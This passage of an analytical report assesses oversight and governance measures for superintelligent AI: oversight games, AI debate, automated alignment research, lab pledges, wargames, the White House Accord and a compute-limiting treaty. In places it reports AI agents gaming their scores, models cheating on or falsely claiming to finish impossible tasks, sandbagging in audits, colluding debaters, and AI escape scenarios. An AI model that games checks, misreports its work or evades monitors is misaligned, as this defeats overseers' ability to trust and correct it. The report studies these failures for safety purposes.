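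| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other three games, but a judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin, while random play almost never wins the other games. So the estimates do not show that any of the four would reliably oversee a much stronger AI, and the success rates fall further as the gap in ability grows.

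Adding rounds helps only if the game favours the overseer. Suppose the target is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. Every round has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each round.

| Overseer's advantage against an equally capable AI | One round | Two rounds | Five rounds |
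|---|---|---|---|
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% |
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

With the 800-point advantage, two rounds cut the jump in half, and the overseer wins each round 91% of the time, so it wins both 83% of the time. Without an advantage, each extra round is another chance to fail. Before anyone relies on a chain of AI overseers, testers should therefore find out whether detecting a trick is easier than inventing one. In Mafia, stronger models improved faster at detection than at deception. In Backdoor Code, they improved faster at attacking, though mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

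The estimates depend on several assumptions. Engels and colleagues played only single rounds and calculated the chains from those results. They assumed that the straight lines continue beyond the models they tested and that a failure in one round does not make the next more likely. They also told models to be deceptive, whereas a model that had learned deception in training might be better at it. Role-playing an escape is also much easier than escaping.

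An outsider could check some of this without any lab's permission, because the games need only ordinary access to models. The most useful check would be to replay the games with 2026 models and compare the results with the lines fitted in 2025. If the lines cannot predict the results of models one year newer, nobody should use them to predict ASI.

### Debate between AI systems

Debate may deserve a better test than that game. Suppose an ASI claims that a million-line program contains no backdoor. A human judge could not check the whole program, but a rival ASI could point to the ten lines it considers malicious, and the judge would have to examine only those. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. As *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains, they used complexity theory to show that a weak judge can assess claims about computations it could not perform itself.

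*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that in early experiments, standard debate often failed to make judges more accurate than simple alternatives did on reading-comprehension questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three later experiments, from 2023 and 2024, that compared debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Judges did better with debaters than with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Doing better than consultancy is a fairly low standard, since a judge with one unreliable adviser and no opposing view has little to go on.

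The newest results differ between human and AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), from October, accounts for what judges believed before the debate, because a judge who already knew the answer would make debate look effective. Human judges improved, but AI judges mostly did not, and the results varied a lot between models. In one analysis, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. Neither change is strong evidence by itself (*p* = 0.044 and 0.068), especially because the researchers tested several settings. Still, a lab planning to replace human judges with cheaper AI ones could not assume that debate would work equally well.

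Judges can also go wrong even when everything the debaters tell them is true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a debate may verify the right claim while steering how the judge interprets it. For example, both sides might agree that a model passed 99% of its safety tests, and the judge might be reassured even though every failed test involved sabotage.

One alternative is to have the AI systems work together to narrow their disagreement to points that the judge can check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports that this made judges 12.9% more accurate on average. The benefit was clearest when the judge was much weaker than the AI systems, as people would be with an ASI. But the method requires the systems to cooperate, and two misaligned systems might collude against the judge.

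### Letting AI do the safety research

If people cannot work out how to make an ASI safe, AI systems might do it for them. In the best-known test of this idea, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking.

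For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared their results. Each method was scored by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, so raising a model from 40% to 70% would close half the gap. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents.

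The best methods improved performance on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In another experiment with one failure at a time, agents that practised on only one benchmark did not find methods that worked more widely, so the variety of tests mattered.

The comparison with people is less convincing. Twenty-eight safety researchers, averaging 2.5 years of experience, submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores exaggerates the agents' success. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* presents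 the result "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence that Claude can find promising methods for people to refine.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's most striking figures. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

Another experiment comes closer to the ASI problem, because a weaker model trained a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found training data that closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% of the gap in the released version. However, the two models were nearly equal in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general capability index. Sonnet 5 also practised on the same type of automated audit that produced the final score.

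A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The monitor and the agents were all copies of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because this model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

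Two of the three authors are connected to Anthropic, so the claim that AI can reduce measured failures in small models should get a 3 at most. Independent replication could quite easily raise it to a 4, because the code and benchmarks are public and running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the chips, at Chen and colleagues' estimate of about $4 per agent-hour. An independent team could also give human researchers the same number of attempts as the agents, but it could not repeat the experiment on the unreleased version of Opus 4.8.

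### Research that looks right and is wrong

All ten failures had benchmarks, so the agents could tell whether they were making progress, but there is no benchmark for a hidden goal that appears only after release. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) examines what could go wrong when AI takes over this less measurable work.

The plan they examine starts with an AI that people have confirmed is not scheming. It helps to produce a safety assessment of its successor, which then helps to assess the next model, and so on up to ASI. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could end in disaster even if none of the models schemes, because the research could contain mistakes that nobody notices. They give several reasons why AI research might be worse than human research in this respect:

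- Training rewards work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones people tend to miss.
- AI makes strange mistakes. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is a test.
- Copies of one model share blind spots, so ten papers by them may amount to much less than ten pieces of evidence.
- People may be unable to follow an argument about ASI at all.

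Current models make false claims about their work when tasks are hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. People can usually catch these cases. The worry is about subtler errors, for which there is less evidence because they are harder to catch.

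Debate would not fully solve this, because judges would still have to decide how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, and existing methods do not work well on evidence with shared weaknesses. This criticism is somewhat more credible because Irving, who helped invent debate, co-wrote the paper.

They also suggest tests that outsiders could run now. Non-experts could use AI to judge work in a field where experts know the answers, which imitates people supervising an ASI. Or a red team could have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team could search for them with AI help. Auditors who looked for sabotaged research projects did poorly, which suggests that the second team would struggle.

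### What the labs' plans cover

In a 2025 review of company strategies, the Future of Life Institute concluded that ASI is outside the scope of Google DeepMind's technical plan. In the plan, Shah and colleagues consider AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and set aside "novel risks from superintelligence as future work". They do expect AI to surpass human ability, and they want AI systems to help people supervise it, so parts of the plan may be useful for ASI.

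Google DeepMind's later plan, from June 2026, focuses on limiting the damage if alignment fails. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), the plan treats AI agents as potential rogue insiders and allows for the possibility that nobody will ever fully solve alignment.

The other leading labs have published even less of a plan. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no explicit strategy from Anthropic or OpenAI for keeping AGI aligned or under control, and no estimate from either of how likely their methods are to fail. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build an automated researcher to help align superintelligence, but the team broke up the following year after its leaders left. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if safety turned out to be unsolvable, its role would be to provide evidence of this and push for a halt. The labs may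 have private plans, but someone building a map can't give them credit for plans that nobody outside has seen.

### Extending step by step, or failing without warning

The case for extending today's methods depends on continuous progress. Shah and colleagues assume that general ability will not jump suddenly as labs gradually add computing power and research effort, although the steps could come very quickly. Developers could then test their methods on each new model and fix them before the next. On this view, a measure only has to work for the next few models, not for every possible ASI. Claude Sonnet 5's work on its slightly stronger successor is a small piece of evidence that one such step is possible.

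The argument against relying on tests of weaker models is that a mistake at the decisive step could be impossible to correct. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science usually corrects its errors through later experiments, but people might release a misaligned ASI before they discover the error in its safety assessment. Steady progress in ability also does not guarantee early warning of danger. In the curve that Engels and colleagues use, an AI's skill at a game can stay flat for a long time as its general ability grows, then start to rise. A tester who had seen only the flat part would conclude that smarter models are no more dangerous.

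A recent case supports both sides. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admits that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that behaviour. Step-by-step improvement is supposed to work this way, but it worked here because Anthropic still controlled the models after the audits failed.

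Past successes give limited reassurance. If ten handovers from one model to the next all went well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), even assuming the eleventh handover resembles the others. Risk also builds up over repeated handovers, so if each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that 14 in a row succeed is 49%.

Extending methods step by step is therefore a reasonable way to learn about early AGI, but it does not yet provide evidence about ASI. Testers can make the approach stricter by publishing a forecast before each new model, such as "our examiners will find at least 85% of planted goals". If the result is much worse than the forecast, the old trend no longer holds, and the lab should not take another step until somebody can explain why.

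### What to print in the ASI column

All of these measures still get a 1 for ASI. To show how they differ, each cell should also state how far the tests went and what has to be true for the measure to work beyond that point.

| Measure | Furthest relevant test | What has to be true for ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment audit | Planted goals and sabotage in today's models | The model cannot fool its examiners or their AI tools |
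| Weak-to-strong training | Models that learned from weaker ones, on questions with known answers | The ASI already understands what people want, and their labels point to it |
| Debate | Human and AI judges of current models | True answers are easier to defend, and the debaters do not collude |
| Automated safety research | Ten measurable failures, and one model slightly stronger than its AI researcher | People or trusted AI can recognise wrong research |

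The cell should also distinguish "untested" from "expected to fail". For example, weak-to-strong training is untested for ASI. A rule requiring engineers to read and understand all of an AI's code is expected to fail, because the definition of ASI implies that it could write code they can't follow.

For the running example, the cell might read: "Grade 1, untested. Examiners have found some planted goals in today's models but failed to identify models that were sandbagging. No test has involved a model that outperforms its examiners at most intellectual tasks. No one should rely on this audit once a model can recognise it or predict how it works." A regulator can apply the last sentence before ASI arrives by asking the lab for test results showing whether each new model can do either.

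## Testing governance measures against rivalry between labs and states

An alignment audit can fail even when everyone involved wants it to work. Rules, pledges and treaties usually fail because someone gains by breaking them. No experiment on a model can show whether a lab would skip an audit to release before a competitor, so testers have to study the people who are supposed to comply. They can ask four questions about each measure:

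- Who can defect, including those who never agreed to it?
- What would they gain?
- How soon would others notice?
- What would happen to the defector?

Suppose a law forbids release without a safety certificate, and a lab that ignores it earns an extra $50 million a month. If the regulator notices after four months, the lab has gained $200 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it, and neither would a $300 million fine if the lab thought it had only a 50% chance of having to pay. In general, breaking a rule is profitable if *g* × *t* is greater than *p* × *F*, where *g* is the monthly gain, *t* is the months before anyone notices, *p* is the chance of punishment and *F* is its cost.

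States are harder to deter than labs because no court can reliably fine them. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies a standard model, the prisoner's dilemma, to this problem. Suppose two states get 3 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point instead of 3. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that rivals who play a game of this kind only once end up sabotaging each other, although both would do better by cooperating.

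The danger of the technology can change this result. Suppose that if either state races, it also creates a risk of catastrophe that lowers both states' payoffs by 1.5 points on average. Racing alone is now worth 2.5, less than the 3 from holding back together. But if the other state races, racing is worth −0.5 and holding back −1.5, so a state should hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. Root also adds risks such as misalignment and misuse to the model, and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation. A treaty would then depend on whether each side believes in the danger and can check what the other is doing.

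### Playing the rivals

In a tabletop exercise, people take the roles of rival labs and governments and make their decisions under pressure. To test the certificate law, the organisers could run one like this:

1. Give each team a lab or a government to lead, and a private goal that makes cheating tempting. One lab might run out of money unless it releases a model within a year.
2. Put the law in force in half of the games, chosen at random, and leave it out of the others.
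3. In each turn, which might stand for six months, let the teams negotiate openly and then hand in secret orders, such as "skip the audit" or "steal the rival's model".
4. Have umpires work out the results using rules they fixed beforehand. They tell each team only what it could have found out in reality.
5. Afterwards, reveal the secret orders in a debrief and ask the players why they complied or cheated.

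Intelligence Rising, one of the longest-running games about an AI race, began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and got firmer rules a year later. Players lead the US, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all of which want to build radically transformative AI. After reviewing 43 games over four years, its facilitators found that races destabilised the simulated world, and that players often reached international agreements that then came under strain. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises also strongly influenced the outcome. These are the facilitators' impressions, and a map would need data on how many agreements collapsed and why.

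*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise using a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players, who advise the American president, learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support.

Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also favoured more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. A treaty's chances may therefore depend as much on leaders' beliefs about AGI as on the treaty's text.

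However, the players learn China's decision from an intelligence report, so this format cannot show whether China would keep an agreement. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends an exercise on when and how the US might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The exercise would be more informative if it included a Chinese team that can respond, and a second set of games in which China considers stopping the US.

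Two other RAND exercises are more about preparedness than rivalry. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four sessions of a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a cyberattack. The players' priorities included tougher infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten runs with 119 participants, who faced a virus made with AI. Their proposals included better biological surveillance and closer monitoring of the spread of dangerous AI.

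### How far to trust a game

Each scenario has been run only a few times. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, an average of fewer than six per scenario. Each run lasted two hours, and together they took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts its total at hundreds of simulations. Even if an agreement survived all six runs of one scenario, its true failure rate could be as high as 39% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

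None of these exercises had a control group of similar games played without the measure. Even with a control group, a small number of games may not show whether the measure works. Suppose a lab releases an unaudited model in eight of ten games without the certificate law and in three of ten with it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so the organisers would need more games to be confident that the law made a difference.

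Players also tend to know what the designers think. Someone who joins an exercise run by people worried about AI races can guess that a treaty counts as a good ending, and risks nothing by cooperating when no real company or election is at stake. Organisers can recruit some players who disagree with them, such as sales executives and military planners, and pay players a small prize for reaching their private goals. Games are still most useful for revealing ways to cheat that nobody had thought of. If one team finds a loophole, the drafters can close it without knowing how common such cheating would be.

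### Pledges that labs dropped, and pauses they made

Real events are a harder test because real money is at stake. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change was public, but Anthropic could make it by rewriting its own document, faced no legal penalty, and gained the freedom to keep up with its rivals.

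Anthropic's position has some logic, because if only the most careful lab stops, a less careful one may get to AGI first. But labs are most tempted to cut corners when their competitors are close behind, and that is when the new policy no longer commits Anthropic to pausing. A map should record any pledge with such a condition as failing in a race, however sincerely the company meant it.

The summer of 2026, however, showed that labs can stop some training in the middle of a race without a law that makes them do it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause after further incidents. Anthropic's pause came about six months after it had dropped its pledge,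 which suggests that a lab's written commitments are a poor guide to its conduct, since it may do more than they require as well as less.

These pauses were partial, and the companies decided for themselves when to resume. They also followed public embarrassments, which give a company legal and commercial reasons to look careful. A model with a hidden goal might cause no incident until it was too late, so the pauses are weak evidence that a lab would stop because of a worrying audit that nobody outside the lab had seen.

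### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits and enforces repairs. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

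The companies have since agreed to some dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they met officials on 3 December and agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then.

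Outsiders could easily notice a company missing one of these dates, but a weak audit by a firm the company chose would be much harder to spot. That is how an accord like this could turn into safety-washing. Companies that never signed can ignore it, and a signatory that breaks it saves time and money and faces no penalty under the Accord itself.

Breaking it could still have consequences under other laws. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that lied about its audits might face legal risk.

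According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is weighing whether to give the Accord legal force. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Until the deadlines pass, the claim that the Accord makes labs behave more safely should get a 1, the grade for an argument without a test. In February 2027 the graders can check which companies hired an auditor, what access the auditor got and whether any board committee ordered a repair.

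### A treaty to halt the path to ASI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more ambitious measure, a treaty under which the US and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

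| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring, with approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start below the training compute of many existing models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

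Monitoring depends on finding the chips. Each country would have 120 days to move its clusters to sites that inspectors can visit. This would apply to every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. For a run between the two main limits, inspectors from both the US and China would be at the site, and either could refuse permission.

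The treaty would also ban research that makes frontier AI more capable. Governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. If a country tried to build ASI anyway, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project.

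A signatory with a secret project could undermine the treaty, and so could a country that never joined. Either might gain a lasting military advantage, so the threat of a later fine would do little to deter it. Other countries would have to stop the project before it succeeded.

How soon they would notice depends on the size of the project. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 73 days to reach the 10²³ limit on retraining older models. The treaty allows clusters of this size outside the monitored sites, so the retraining limit is much easier to break unseen than the main one.

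The response could also be slow. The treaty's Executive Council would start with two members, the US and China, and decide by consensus. Its tasks include approving challenge inspections, which a country can request when it suspects cheating. A member hiding a violation might therefore be able to block an inspection. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by having the US and China also monitor each other with their own satellites and spies.

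### Objections to the treaty

The most obvious objection is that the great powers will not sign an agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and propose starting with less demanding steps such as transparency measures. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to move leaders who understand it. RAND's players were split, and those who took the safety risks seriously leaned towards an understanding with China, which gives this some support. But the argument works only if leaders accept the 10% figure, which experts dispute.

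A halt by a few countries wouldn't last long either. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the US and China stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

A limit on computation also weakens as methods improve. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a training run at the treaty's limit would produce a model that takes nine times as much computation today. A single invention can also reduce the requirement suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by an estimated factor of 7.2. This is why the treaty restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea". The research restrictions are also the hardest part of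 the treaty to verify, because researchers can develop new ideas without a data centre.

Critics may also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because an ASI built by a company might end up under the control of one to ten people. That is a fair answer to critics who want no limits, but it is less convincing against those who prefer ordinary licensing and audits, which would need much less surveillance.

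Others may find the treaty too weak. Countries would keep their chips, so one that withdrew could quickly start a large training run. If it had destroyed its chips, it might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. They also warn that limits on training would not be enough once an AI could do much of AI research itself, because governments would then also have to control how people use existing models. The experiments with automated safety researchers in 2026 suggest that this point is closer than it was when they wrote.

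### One national project instead

The opposite approach is to win the race under government control. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) sets out how to make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether the US should centralise development.

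Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The project would need a safety case to continue past fixed checkpoints, and a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could stop it from training a new model. Warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

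A single national project would remove much of the rivalry between American labs, since they would no longer compete to release first, but it could worsen rivalry with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of an intense security dilemma, in which each state's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the US and China are in a race to AGI yet. If that is right, a national project intended to win such a race might start one.

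The project's board would also face Anthropic's problem on a larger scale, because a president who believed that China was months from AGI would have a strong reason to overrule a pause. To keep other options open, Hastings-Woodhouse includes a team that prepares for diplomacy and another that develops ways to verify a treaty. These teams could in principle make a national project a step towards an agreement like MIRI's.

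### Three scenarios for each measure

Graders can compare such different measures by asking how each would fare if everyone cooperated, if labs or states raced, and if most cooperated but one defected. "Holds" in the table means that people would probably follow the measure and that it would still work.

| Measure | Cooperation | Race | One defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's own pledge to pause | Holds | Fails: the lab withdraws it | Fails: the defector carries on |
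| White House Accord | Holds | Doubtful: nobody can enforce it | Fails: the defector faces no set penalty |
| Certificate law in one country | Holds | Doubtful: the government may suspend it | Doubtful: a foreign lab may be out of reach |
| MIRI's treaty | Holds | Fails: rivals refuse to sign, or leave | Doubtful: others must notice and act in time |
| Centralised US project | Holds | Doubtful: leaders may overrule a pause | Fails: it has no power over a foreign project |
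| Better-protected power grids | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Protecting power grids is the only measure here that holds up in all three scenarios, because a country gains from protecting its own grid whatever its rivals do. It is also the least ambitious measure. Scher and colleagues argue that defences will not be enough against ASI, since attackers may get new abilities before defenders have prepared for them. The map should therefore list the result of the rivalry test separately, next to the evidence grade, because a measure can hold up under rivalry and still be inadequate.

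Each cell should also state its basis: "argued" if graders reasoned it out, "played" if teams tested it in games, or "observed" if it happened. Most of the cells above are only argued. If a measure holds in all three scenarios, the map could mark it and show the weakest of the three bases, so the power grids would get "holds in all three (argued)". Before upgrading a cell to "played", the organisers should require at least ten games that reward cheating, run by a team that did not design the measure. A real failure should override any number of successful games. In January 2026 graders might have rated Anthropic's pledge "doubtful (argued)" in a race, and in February they would have had to change that to "fails (observed)".
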